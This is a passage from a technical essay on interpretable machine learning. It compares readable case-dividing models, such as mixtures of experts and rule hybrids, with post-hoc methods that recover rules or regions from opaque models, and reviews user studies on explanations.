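The choice of readable model also matters. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For regression, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical expression that fits the data, did best, and linear formulas did worst. For classification, most methods performed so similarly that no stable ranking emerged. A researcher who tests only a linear formula will therefore probably overstate how much accuracy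 is lost by using a readable model, at least for regression.

### Many good models, many possible divisions

Rudin's explanation for the small cost relies on the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that are about as accurate as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film by Akira Kurosawa in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$, $f^*$ is the best model in a class $\mathcal{F}$, and $\epsilon$ is the loss we would tolerate, the set is

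$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\}$$

A tolerance of one percentage point is often realistic, because analysts can't detect smaller differences. Suppose two models are tested on the same 400 rows, and on 40 of those rows one model is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy is then about 1.6 points.

If the Rashomon set is large and varied, it may well contain a readable model, and using that model loses at most $\epsilon$ in accuracy. This seems most likely when outcomes are noisy, because much of the error is then noise that no model can remove. Analysts therefore have good reason to look for such a model, but no guarantee of finding one. When Wang and Lin predicted whether New York police would frisk someone they had stopped, the best opaque model was 70.2% accurate and the best readable one 68.6%. When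 they predicted whether drivers would accept a coupon, the figures were 77.4% and 67.8%.

A drawback of a large Rashomon set is that several different divisions may fit the data equally well. Suppose the building's records show whether the canteen is open, and this agrees with the calendar on 99% of days. A model that uses the canteen as its switch applies the wrong formula on the other 1%, where its mean squared error is $4\sigma^2$. Its overall error is $0.04\sigma^2$, only 2% of the variance in demand. In a 100-day test, the canteen model and the calendar model have a 37% chance of making identical forecasts every day.

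A reader of the canteen model would conclude that temperature affects demand only when the canteen is open. If the canteen then closed for a month of repairs, the model's predictions for working days would not depend on temperature or the number of people. The model uses exactly the rules it shows, but good accuracy is weak evidence that those rules are the real regularities when a different set of rules is just as accurate. The near-optimal trees for the bicycle data show that this also happens in practice.

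On ten datasets, the full TICL³ method was nearly as accurate as a version without the shared formula (89.9% versus 90.2%). The full method gave every prediction a formula with some non-zero coefficients, but the other version did so for only 68% of predictions and gave no reasons for the rest.

Refitting the model on other data, as suggested for the Monday coefficients, can expose an unstable division. But a gate can also appear in every refit because it is a near copy of the real cause, and recognizing that requires someone who knows how the building works.

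### Case-dividing models in 2014

Eto and colleagues tested FAB/HME, the algorithm behind NEC's method, on nine benchmark datasets in 2014. The models averaged 9.7 experts with 5.1 features each, or roughly 50 coefficients in total. On most datasets, their errors were close to those of a kernel method, an opaque model that predicts from a new input's similarity to the training examples.

The clear exception was kin8nm, a simulation of a robot arm with eight joints, where FAB/HME had an error of 0.67 and the kernel method 0.28. The effect of turning one joint depends on the angles of the others and changes smoothly with them. We expect a few linear formulas with sharp boundaries to fit this kind of relationship badly.

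On the office building's energy data, FAB/HME had an error of 0.195 with six experts, and a decision tree with 256 leaves had 0.197. Putting formulas in the cases made the model far shorter without making it less accurate. Because the comparison is with a tree, it shows the benefit of the formulas but not how much accuracy a model loses by being readable.

### Two mixtures from 2026

FAB/HME uses the same type of expert in every case. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chatterjee, Dey and Bose, 2026) lets the type vary. It combines shallow decision trees, linear formulas and quadratic discriminant models, which fit a normal distribution to each class and can therefore draw curved boundaries. A linear gate weights the experts, and a form of EM trains the gate and experts together.

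On eight real datasets, the better of two versions of this mixture beat a random forest on three, tied on one and lost on four. It lost by 5 points on wine samples and by 7 on sonar echoes. Its largest win was on census data about incomes, where it was 85.0% accurate and the forest 78.9%. We suspect the forest was badly tuned, since Wang and Lin's forest reached 85.6% on data from the same census. The reporting also favours the mixture, because whenever one expert handled more than 90% of the inputs, as on the census data, Chatterjee and colleagues also trained that expert alone and reported the higher accuracy.

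The mixture isn't always easy to read either. The quadratic expert handled 67% of the sonar data, which has 60 features. With that many features, an unrestricted quadratic model needs 1,830 variances and covariances for each class. The final prediction also blends all the experts, so it has the same drawback as other soft gates.

When Chatterjee and colleagues tested a mixture on rice grains, it spread the grains over all three types of expert, but a mixture made only of trees was within one point of its accuracy. At least two quite different divisions therefore fit the data about equally well. This makes us doubt the researchers' suggestion that if a mixture keeps using several types of expert, the data may contain regions with different structures.

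*Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) divides the effect of each feature into cases instead of dividing the whole model. The prediction is a sum of one contribution per feature, as in an EBM, but each feature has several small expert networks instead of a single curve. A gate weights the experts using all the features, so temperature can have one effect on working days and another on closed days. A plot for each feature shows the highest and lowest contributions its experts could make at each value, and these limits hold for every possible input.

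The model was about as accurate as the opaque models it was compared with. On house prices, its error was 0.451, compared with 0.443 for XGBoost and 0.558 for the best strictly additive model. On four datasets about hospital patients, incomes and credit, its AUC was within 0.003 of the best opaque model's.

How readable the model is depends on how far each contribution can vary within its limits. Xiong and colleagues measure this with an additivity score. If $o_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$, its score is essentially

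$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[o_i \mid x_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(o_i)}$$

and the model's score is the average over all features. A score of 1 means that the contribution depends only on the feature's own value, so one curve describes it completely. In the building model, temperature contributes $x_1$ on half of the days and nothing on the rest. The numerator is $\sigma^2/4$ and the denominator $\sigma^2/2$, which gives a score of 0.5. Someone who knows the temperature but not the kind of day knows only that the contribution is either $x_1$ or zero.

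A penalty on disagreement between a feature's experts pushes the score towards 1. On the house prices, this had a clear cost:

| Strength of penalty | Additivity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

With Xiong and colleagues' default penalty of 0.1, the gate's use of other features accounts for an average of 44% of the variance in a feature's contribution. Restricting each feature to a single curve raises the error by 29% and makes the model slightly worse than an EBM. Most of the accuracy gain over additive models therefore comes from the gate, much as it did in Ismail and colleagues' sales forecasts.

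Xiong and colleagues argue that their model is simpler to inspect than additive models with two-way tables, because it needs only one plot per feature. We don't think this comparison is quite fair, because the gate has a separate set of weights for every ordered pair of features. Anyone who wants to know why a contribution is high or low within its limits must inspect about as many parts as in the models with tables.

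### Readable rules for some of the inputs

Instead of paying for readability on every input, a developer can use readable rules only where they are accurate enough. Wang and Lin's hybrid models work this way. They start with an opaque model that someone has already trained, and need only its predictions. Training then looks for a short set of rules that minimises

$$\text{error rate} + \alpha_1 \times \text{number of conditions} - \alpha_2 \times \text{transparency}$$

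where transparency is the share of inputs that the rules decide. If an input matches a rule, the rule gives the answer, and if it matches none, the opaque model does. A larger $\alpha_2$ sends more inputs to the rules.

In their census example, the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Two rules decide 71.6% of cases, and both predict a lower income:

- no capital gains or losses, at most 13 years of education, no bachelor's degree, and a job outside technical support
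- aged 41 or under, no capital gains, under 40 hours of work a week, and not married to a civilian.

The hybrid gives readable reasons in almost three-quarters of cases and is 85.0% accurate, only 0.6 percentage points below the opaque model alone (85.6%). But the hybrid has no rule that predicts a high income, so all of those predictions come from the opaque model. In lending, a similar hybrid could give readable reasons only to applicants with the most obvious outcomes.

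A second version replaces the rules with a linear score and two thresholds. Cases that score above the upper threshold get one answer, cases below the lower threshold get the other, and the opaque model classifies the cases in between. In one such model, the linear score classified 39% of the census cases, and overall accuracy was 86.1%, slightly better than the opaque model alone.

The effect of transparency on accuracy varied between datasets. On the census data, accuracy barely fell until the readable part handled about half of the inputs. On a survey of young people exposed to violence, accuracy rose slightly when the readable part handled 80% of inputs, then fell quickly as it handled more. On the coupon and police stop data, accuracy fell steadily from the start.

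In the rule-based hybrid, the rules also determine which inputs they handle, so a person can tell in advance which inputs will get a readable reason. That isn't possible in a mixture with a neural gate and an opaque fallback.

### Training under the guidance of a neural network

Seo and Li suspect that readable mixtures lag behind neural networks more because of how people train the mixtures than because of what the mixtures can represent. If so, a network could help find a good division during training without being part of the finished model.

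Seo, Lin and Li (2021), in *Mixture of Linear Models Co-supervised by Deep Neural Networks*, did this in four steps.

1. Train a neural network, then cluster the outputs of each of its hidden layers. Training examples that fall into the same cluster at every layer form a cell.
2. Fit a linear formula in each cell, using its own examples and 100 artificial inputs that the network has labelled.
3. Merge cells whose formulas make similar predictions.
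4. Learn to assign new inputs to the merged cells from the original features, so that predictions no longer need the network.

The artificial inputs matter because a small cell may contain too few real examples to fit a formula, whereas the network can label as many inputs as necessary. The results on five datasets were:

| Task | Linear model | Guided mixture | Neural network | Regions in the mixture |
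|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cancer survival (AUC) | 0.888 | 0.891 | 0.907 | 10 |
| Melanoma survival (AUC) | 0.702 | 0.742 | 0.777 | 10 |
| Parkinson's disease (AUC) | 0.789 | 0.851 | 0.833 | 3 |
| Bicycle rentals (error) | 140.3 | 66.7 | 47.6 | 150 |
| House prices (error) | 0.727 | 0.584 | 0.517 | 30 |

On bicycle rentals, the mixture closed 79% of the gap between the linear model and the network, but its error was 40% higher than the network's. It used 150 formulas over 16 features, or 2,400 coefficients. The Parkinson's model had only three regions, but one of its formulas had 700 non-zero coefficients. The new assignment step is also hard to read, because it compares each input with a bell-shaped distribution for every original cell and then blends the formulas. For the house prices, Seo and colleagues could not find concise rules to describe the regions.

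Seo and Li's later system, SEE-Net, has a simpler switch. In the first stage of training, a guiding network learns to divide the inputs into a few groups with a linear formula in each. In the second, a linear gate learns to reproduce that division while the formulas adjust to it. The training objective is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L(\hat y_i, y_i) + \lambda\,K(w_i \,\|\, v_i)\Big]$$

where the first term is the prediction error and the second measures how far the gate's weights $v_i$ are from the guiding network's weights $w_i$. Training in a single stage worked less well, because the gate had no useful division to learn from.

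On two tabular medical datasets, SEE-Net, which divides patients into groups, scored slightly higher than logistic regression, which uses a single formula for all patients. Its AUC was 0.761 compared with 0.739 for melanoma survival, and 0.778 compared with 0.765 for Parkinson's disease. Neither difference was statistically significant, so these results don't establish that dividing patients into groups improved on a single formula.

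### Images and text

The loss of accuracy is much clearer for images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, SEE-Net's readable model had an AUC of 0.775. The version that kept the guiding network's own division had 0.859, so much of the loss came from replacing the network's switch with a linear one. Seo and Li explain that simple features don't describe these photographs well. The comparison also understates the loss, because their opaque models were small. Large pretrained networks classify more than 99% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

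SEE-Net and a neural network both reached an AUC of 0.999 on handwritten digits. But SEE-Net's formulas used the outputs of the guiding network's first layer, because the brightness of a single pixel means little by itself. Although the formulas were linear, a reader would first have to work out what each learned filter detects. Such a model is only partly readable by Lipton's standard of decomposability, however few cases it has.

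Short rules can do reasonably well at sorting texts into two categories. Wang and Lin used hybrids to predict a film's financial success from its reviews and to identify helpful Yelp reviews, and accuracy fell as transparency rose, much as it did on their tabular data. Open-ended tasks such as answering questions or writing text are far harder, and no model made of readable rules comes close to a large language model at them. A rule can capture the combination of "not" and "bad", but ordinary writing has too many such combinations to list, and their meaning depends on order and context.

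## Can the cases be recovered from an opaque model after training?

If an opaque model is clearly more accurate than a readable one, a developer can keep the opaque model and look for its cases after training. A surrogate is a tree or a set of rules that imitates the whole model. Aggregation explains many individual predictions and merges the results into a few rules. Regional methods split the inputs into groups on which the model behaves similarly and describe each group. None of these approaches guarantees that the groups it finds are the ones the model treats differently.

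### Imitating the whole model

An analyst trains a surrogate to predict the opaque model's outputs, even where those outputs are wrong.

In forests and other tree ensembles, every path is already a candidate rule. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) selects a few of these rules by criteria such as fidelity and coverage. One global rule for the census data predicts an income above $50,000 for people aged 28 to 60 who have capital gains above about $7,055 and work at most 89 hours a week. The rule doesn't cover anyone without large capital gains, and its condition on hours excludes hardly anyone.

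According to the survey *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), rule extraction usually gives only an approximation of a model's global behaviour. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives a bound on the error when a tree with $|T|$ nodes and a constant in each leaf approximates a function of $d$ features:

$$\text{error} = O\big(V \cdot |T|^{-1/d}\big)$$

where $V$ measures how much the function varies. Halving this bound takes $2^d$ times as many nodes, which is 32 times for the building's five inputs and 16,384 times for the office forecaster's 14. This is only an upper limit, and a particular model may need a far smaller tree.

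The form of the surrogate also affects which cases it can find. As with training on the original data, a greedy tree with constant leaves splits first on temperature, while a tree with linear leaves can split first on the calendar.

Surrogates do have one advantage over models trained on records, since the analyst can query the opaque model on invented inputs. In the building's records, working days and the canteen's opening days almost always coincide. If the model takes both the calendar and the canteen's opening days as inputs, the analyst can invent working days when the canteen is closed and see which input the model's output depends on.

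### Merging explanations of single predictions

*Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) proposed starting from local explanations as a more promising approach than imitating the whole model. The method arranges similar explanations in a hierarchy and chooses a collection that balances fidelity against the number and size of the rules. GLocalX works in a similar way, merging similar local rules into more general ones.

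*Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules* (Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis, 2024) compared GLocalX with Anchors on 20 datasets. GLocalX produced significantly fewer rules but had significantly lower fidelity. The paper's own method, CEGA, looks for conditions that often occur together in the explanations for a class. It matched Anchors on fidelity with far fewer rules.

Merging local explanations can't repair bad ones. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) points out that methods usually explain each input independently, so two nearly identical inputs may get inconsistent explanations.

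*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works with any local explainer that marks the important features. The method runs four steps for each class.

1. Explain every sampled input that the model puts in the class, and keep the features with more than 1% of the total attribution.
2. Find sets of features that are important together for at least 1% of these inputs.
3. For each set, draw the smallest box that contains the inputs concerned. If the box also contains inputs from other classes, use a decision tree to cut it into smaller boxes.
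4. Choose a small number of boxes that together cover the class.

Equally accurate networks can give the same prediction for different reasons, so Müller and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of 14 datasets. They counted a set of rules as usable if it had at least one rule per class and better than chance precision. CFIRE failed to produce usable rules for 13 of the 700 networks. Anchors failed on 564 when limited to the same number of rules as CFIRE, and on 65 without a limit, when it used 2.2 times as many rules on average. CFIRE's fidelity to the networks' outputs varied widely between datasets, from an F1-score of 0.87 with about nine rules on spam emails to 0.55 with about 19 rules on types of vehicle.

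CEGA's F1-scores in these tests were low, between 0.09 and 0.57, although Alkhatib and colleagues had found it as faithful as Anchors. Alkhatib and colleagues had explained tree ensembles rather than neural networks, and combined all the matching rules to make a prediction, whereas Müller and colleagues used one rule at a time. Each team also found its own method the best, so we wouldn't rely on either ranking.

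The CFIRE paper presents two rule sets for the same network, which predicts whether someone will donate blood. Only the local explainer used to produce them differs.

| Local explainer | Predict no donation | Predict a donation | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Amount given so far is 250 to 4,250 | Last gift 1 to 4 months ago, and amount is 1,250 to 8,500 | 0.911 |
| Integrated Gradients | Last gift up to 23 months ago, and first gift 2 to 98 months ago | Amount is 4,625 to 8,500 | 0.904 |

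For someone who last gave blood three months ago, first gave 50 months ago and has given 4,500 c.c. in total, the LIME rules predict a donation and the Integrated Gradients rules predict none. Both sets describe the same network, so one of them must be wrong about what it predicts for this person, and their precision is too similar to show which.

The rules within a set can conflict too. Someone who has given 2,000 and last gave three months ago meets both LIME rules. CFIRE then applies the more accurate rule, so the rules have a hidden order, which also makes other rule sets hard to read.

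Errors in the local explanations also carry over. On our working day in the building, SHAP gives each of the five features between 9% and 32% of the total attribution when it compares that day with all days. All five pass CFIRE's 1% threshold, so its first step fails to show that servers and pumps are irrelevant.

### R-LOCO: grouping inputs by what the model loses

The regional method that did better than SHAP and LIME in Amoukou and Brunel's controlled tests is R-LOCO ("regional leave out covariates"), which doesn't start from attributions.

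1. Train a predictor $f_0$ on all the features, and for each feature $j$ another predictor $f_{-j}$ that doesn't have it.
2. For each row of data, measure how much the loss grows without each feature. With squared error, and leaving out a constant scaling factor, this is
$$\Delta_j(x) = \big(y - f_{-j}(x)\big)^2 - \big(y - f_0(x)\big)^2$$
3. Cluster the rows by their lists of losses $(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_p)$, not by their feature values.
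4. Average the losses in each cluster, and report that average as the explanation for every member.

A new input joins the cluster whose members are closest to it in the original features. The published rule compares total rather than average distances, which favours small clusters.

R-LOCO needs only a table of inputs and outputs, not access to the opaque model. The result describes the model if $y$ is the model's output, and the data if $y$ is the real outcome. Amoukou and Brunel used boosted trees for the predictors in the first step, so even when $y$ is the model's output, the method describes the opaque model through trees that approximate it.

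With exact predictors and readings spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, the building gives these losses:

| | Temperature | People | Servers | Pumps | Kind of day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our working day | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| A closed day with the same readings | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Average of all working days | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Average of all closed days | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

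The zeros separate the two kinds of day, and R-LOCO's scores correctly show that servers and pumps don't matter on working days. But the scores don't show whether a higher temperature raises or lowers the forecast, and they give temperature and people equal importance on our working day, even though temperature contributed twice as much. Amoukou and Brunel mention that an analyst could fit a linear formula in each cluster instead. For the building, that would recover the two original formulas.

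The clusters still need a readable rule for which inputs belong to each one. Amoukou and Brunel trained a small decision tree to predict each input's cluster in their version of the building, where the switch is a number. The tree split first on that number at zero, the true boundary. When they clustered the raw feature values instead, the tree split first on a feature that the model never uses. However, the published R-LOCO tree does not separate the two cases, because it assigns the same cluster to every input below the boundary and, by our calculation, to 78% of the inputs above it.

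### The guarantee and where it fails

Amoukou and Brunel consider models that apply a linear formula in each of several box-shaped regions. They prove that if a cluster lies entirely inside one region, its importance scores depend only on that region's formula. SHAP has no such guarantee, because it averages coefficients from all the regions.

The proof covers only features that do not help set the boundaries. Removing temperature does not change a working day into a closed day, so the calculation never uses the closed-day formula. Removing the kind of day mixes the two formulas, and that feature's score of 0.30 on our working day depends on the server and pump readings. The theorem is therefore worded too broadly, although its conclusion holds for the features that most readers will ask about.

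Real clusters usually contain some inputs from other regions. Amoukou and Brunel show that the resulting error is proportional to the share of misplaced inputs. If 10% of the building's working-day cluster were closed days, the average score for server load would be about 0.03 instead of zero.

The condition about clusters matters because R-LOCO can fail to find them. Amoukou and Brunel give the example

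$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(x_1)$$

which equals $-x_2$ when $x_1$ is negative and $x_2$ otherwise. Both features are independent and symmetric around zero, so without either one the best prediction is zero. The losses are $(x_2^2, x_2^2)$ in both cases, and no clustering algorithm can separate them.

They fix this by adding the signed differences $f - f_{-1}$ and $f - f_{-2}$ to the list. This gives $(x_2^2, x_2^2, -x_2, -x_2)$ in the first case and $(x_2^2, x_2^2, x_2, x_2)$ in the second, which they describe as easy to distinguish.

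We don't think the repair works. An input with $x_2 = 0.5$ and a negative $x_1$ gets the same list, $(0.25, 0.25, -0.5, -0.5)$, as an input with $x_2 = -0.5$ and a positive $x_1$, although they belong to different cases. Every entry depends only on the output $f$, so clustering can separate positive outputs from negative ones but not the two formulas. The slope with respect to $x_2$ would separate the formulas, since it is $-1$ in one case and $1$ in the other.

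### Other ways to draw the regions

Yang, Rangarajan and Ranka (2018), in *Global Model Interpretation via Recursive Partitioning*, build a tree from local explanations. Let $c^i$ be feature $i$'s contribution to a prediction. Each candidate split on feature $i$ gets the score

$$G = \Big|\,\text{average } c^i \text{ on the left} - \text{average } c^i \text{ on the right}\,\Big|$$

The algorithm takes the split with the highest score, repeats this on each side, and then prunes the tree using held-out data. On the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, the tree for a forest with 92% accuracy had "Posting", "Rutgers" and "com" among its most important words, though they are unrelated to either subject. LIME had revealed this sort of error one post at a time, and the tree showed it for the whole collection.

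This score misses a switch that only redirects inputs. In the building, the calendar's average contribution is zero on both working days and closed days, so its score is zero. Every reading scores 0.5, so the tree splits on a reading first.

*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) shows that many explanation methods disagree because they differ in how they handle interactions, where one feature's effect depends on another feature. To make the methods agree, its FD-Tree splits the inputs into regions where the model is roughly a sum of separate effects. Inside these regions, SHAP agrees better with partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies.

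Splitting the building's data by the calendar removes every interaction at once. SHAP then returns the correct attributions when run separately on working days, and the analyst doesn't have to know about the calendar beforehand.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to disagreements that come from dependence between features. Its algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of rows, so ten times as many rows take about a hundred times as long. The algorithm limits the tree's depth and can penalize each region.

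In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad group features instead of inputs. They prove that if the groups don't interact, one explanation is best by every measure of faithfulness they consider. This wouldn't help with the building. The calendar interacts with all four readings, so all five features would have to go in one group, and the explanation would give that group a single number.

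Working through the two small models by hand, with exact calculations, gives the following comparison:

| Method | Basis for the division | Building | $x_2 \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(x_1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy surrogate tree, constant leaves | Spread of the outputs | Starts with a reading | Finds no useful first split |
| Surrogate tree, linear leaves | Error of the fitted formulas | Finds the calendar | Finds the sign of $x_1$ |
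| Recursive partitioning | Average contributions | Starts with a reading | Finds no useful first split |
| R-LOCO | Loss without each feature | Separates the two kinds of day | Can't separate the cases |
| FD-Tree | Interactions | Finds the calendar | Finds the sign of $x_1$ |

The two methods that succeed on both models search for regions where a simple formula is enough, which is the definition of a case in these models. Every method in the table could still return a result for an opaque model without such regions.

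### Results on real data

Amoukou and Brunel compared R-LOCO with FD-Trees, SHAP and clustered SHAP values on two real datasets, one on diabetes and one on California house prices. The opaque models were boosted trees. For each method, they set the highest-ranked features to zero and measured how much the model's error changed, then did the same with the lowest-ranked features.

On the diabetes data, R-LOCO did best throughout and FD-Trees came second. On the California data, R-LOCO was better at finding the three most important features, and FD-Trees were slightly better beyond those three. R-LOCO was also better at identifying features that didn't matter. Clustering SHAP values did no better than plain SHAP on the diabetes data, as we would expect if SHAP values have already mixed the cases together.

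This test favours R-LOCO, because R-LOCO ranks features by how much the error grows without them and the test measures almost the same thing. Zero is also an arbitrary replacement value, and unless the analyst centres the data first, it is an impossible latitude for a house in California. The test also measures only the ranking of features, so a method could do well even if its regions hardly match the model's real boundaries.

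R-LOCO also has difficulty with correlated features. In the building example, removing the kind of day raises the squared error by $\sigma^2$ if no other feature nearly duplicates it. If the data include the canteen's opening days, the retrained predictor uses those instead, and the error rises by only about $0.04\sigma^2$. The kind of day then looks almost irrelevant, although the opaque model uses it for every forecast.

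### Rules for a rare group

A surrogate for the whole model may describe a small class badly, because errors there barely affect its overall fidelity. Chen, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Regional Explainability by Automatic and Model-agnostic Rule Extraction*, instead search for rules about one chosen output. Their method, AMORE, looks for the conditions $X$ that maximise

$$P(\text{model gives the chosen output} \mid \text{input meets } X)$$

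with a limit on the number of conditions and a minimum number of training examples that meet them.

In one test on a model that predicted diabetes, each method could use only one condition. Both used HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over two to three months.

| | AMORE | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | HbA1c at least 6.643 | HbA1c above 6.349 |
| Patients who meet it | 2,736 | 14,501 |
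| Share for whom the model predicts diabetes | 99.3% | 51.5% |

AMORE's rule is far more reliable but covers much less. From the published scores, we calculate that it covers about 20% of the patients for whom the model predicts diabetes, leaving the rest unexplained, while the tree's rule covers about 56%. The gap in reliability was much smaller for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, where the shares were 86.0% for AMORE's rule and 84.6% for the tree's. On one of two tests of chemical toxicity, the tree's rule was more reliable.

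Such a search can find rules like the sepsis rule, which predicts sepsis if staff recorded a patient's heart rate at least 34 times by the 45th hour and temperature at least 34 times by the 38th. Both conditions depend on how often staff took the readings, not on their values. Staff may check patients more often when they are already worried, in which case the model partly predicts the staff's concern, much as the asthma rule reflected how hospitals treated patients.

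### How much fidelity is enough?

A surrogate that agrees with a model on 95% of inputs misdescribes it on the other 5%, and someone who has only the surrogate can't tell which inputs those are. They could all belong to one group, such as customers with foreign addresses. High fidelity may also mean very little if one output is rare. When a bank's model flags 2% of transactions, a surrogate that never flags anything has a fidelity of 98%.

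Someone who can run both models can compare their outputs on any given input, but only once they have that input. The two models can also give the same output for different reasons, as with the canteen and the calendar. Some methods don't measure fidelity at all. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of it for their trees and don't know how much the lost details matter to the model's predictions.

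Defenders of surrogates can reply that a limited claim with a known error rate is enough for many purposes. "The model predicts diabetes for 99% of patients with an HbA1c of at least 6.643" is useful even though it leaves most of the model unexplained, and anyone with access to the model can test it on new patients. If a test on 1,000 new inputs finds a fidelity of 95%, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. We find this reply convincing when developers report fidelity and coverage for each rule, because a single average could hide a rule that is usually wrong.

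A surrogate tree is most convincing as a debugging tool. A developer who sees "Posting" near the top of the tree can delete the word from some posts, rerun the model and see whether the predictions change. The tree only has to suggest the test, so its fidelity hardly matters. Failing to find a bad rule in the tree is much weaker evidence, because the model may have one that the tree left out. So a bank that has to show its model never uses a certain reason needs more than a high-fidelity surrogate.

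### Recovered cases don't produce the outputs

A surrogate differs from a built-in division even if it matches the opaque model on every input tried, because the opaque model still makes the predictions. If the pneumonia researchers had extracted the asthma rule from their neural network and deleted it from the surrogate, the network would still have predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, whereas deleting the term from the additive model changed its predictions. A recovered rule also goes out of date whenever someone retrains the opaque model, and a logical check of the surrogate's rules proves nothing about the opaque model.

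A developer can remove this difference by using the surrogate to make the predictions. The surrogate's cases then produce the outputs, so its accuracy matters rather than its fidelity. If a model has two possible outputs and is 90% accurate, a surrogate with 95% fidelity is between 85% and 95% accurate, because exactly one of them is right wherever they disagree. Seo, Lin and Li did something similar when they used a neural network to find regions and then made predictions with the linear formulas. If a surrogate is accurate enough, there is little reason to keep the opaque model.

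## Who needs the whole model explained, and who needs one decision explained?

Which explanation people need depends on what they have to decide, and when. Before the lender uses its model, which approves applicants with a high income and low debt and refuses everyone else, a developer or auditor has to judge how the model will treat future applicants. They might ask whether age ever changes the outcome, which the rule shows immediately but explanations of individual decisions may not. A loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model's recommendation on one application. The officer needs the reason for that recommendation and some idea of when the model tends to go wrong, which is a fact about the whole model. A refused applicant wants to know why, whether the lender got something wrong, and what to change before applying again.

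*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) recommends global explanations for developers who debug or audit a model, and reports that users often find local ones more intuitive because they relate to a personal outcome.

This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it can leave applicants without information they need. Suppose a lender refuses someone with a low income and high debt, and tells them only that their debt is too high. That reason is true, and sufficient for a refusal. The applicant pays off the debt and applies again, and the lender refuses again because of the income. An applicant who knew the rule would have seen that both had to change.

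Secrecy can also limit who can see the whole model. A bank can show a supervisor its rules for detecting money laundering, but customers who knew the thresholds could stay just below them.

### Does seeing the formula help people use a model?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear formula. Some saw its coefficients and others saw only the price it predicted. The formula used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

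In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who were given the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary flats, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to copy it.

Seeing the formula also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it prices a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same flat with one bathroom. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than those who couldn't.

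The other experiments help to explain why:

| Experiment | People | What changed | Did visible coefficients make people correct the error less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every flat themselves before seeing the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about the unusual mix of rooms | Yes without the warning, no with it |

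Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers distracted people from the flat itself. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients also did worst at predicting the model's output, following the model and estimating prices, although the researchers noticed this only afterwards.

The researchers chose the three-bathroom flat because they could see from the formula that it would overvalue bathrooms. The same coefficient helped people who examined the model in advance find a weak spot, but it didn't help people who were pricing one flat after another. This is a good argument for giving reviewers the whole model and warning staff when a case looks unusual. It also helps if staff write down their own estimate first.

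The participants were laypeople working online with a single linear formula. An experienced estate agent might notice that a one-bedroom flat had three bathrooms, whatever else the screen showed.

### One formula, two formulas or a new one for every house

Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, chose a problem that one linear formula describes less well. They trained a random forest to price houses in King County, in the United States, from four features: bathrooms, living area, building grade and age. They then compared four ways of explaining the forest, all of them post-hoc:

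| Name in the study | What people see | Average gap from the forest's price |
|---|---|---|
| Global | One formula for all houses | $68,400 |
| Subglobal | One formula for houses under 2,500 square feet and another for larger ones | $48,500 |
| Incremental | A formula for the smaller houses, and adjustments to it for larger ones | $53,800 |
| Local | A new LIME formula for each house | $32,400 |

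In the incremental version, for example, every extra 1,000 square feet adds $95,000 to the price of a smaller house. For a larger house, people add an adjustment of $120,000 to that rate, so every extra 1,000 square feet adds $215,000. Training penalises adjustments, so many of them are close to zero and people have less to remember.

In the main experiment, 160 people each learned one type of explanation over 30 houses, half of them large. For each house, they estimated the price predicted by the forest, first without an explanation and then with one. They then saw the forest's actual prediction.

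When they could see the explanation, people who had the single formula were off by $145,100 on average, and everyone else by $66,000. Without the explanation, the errors were $270,100 and $172,600. People with the single or incremental formulas took about 47 seconds per house, compared with 56 seconds for the other two groups.

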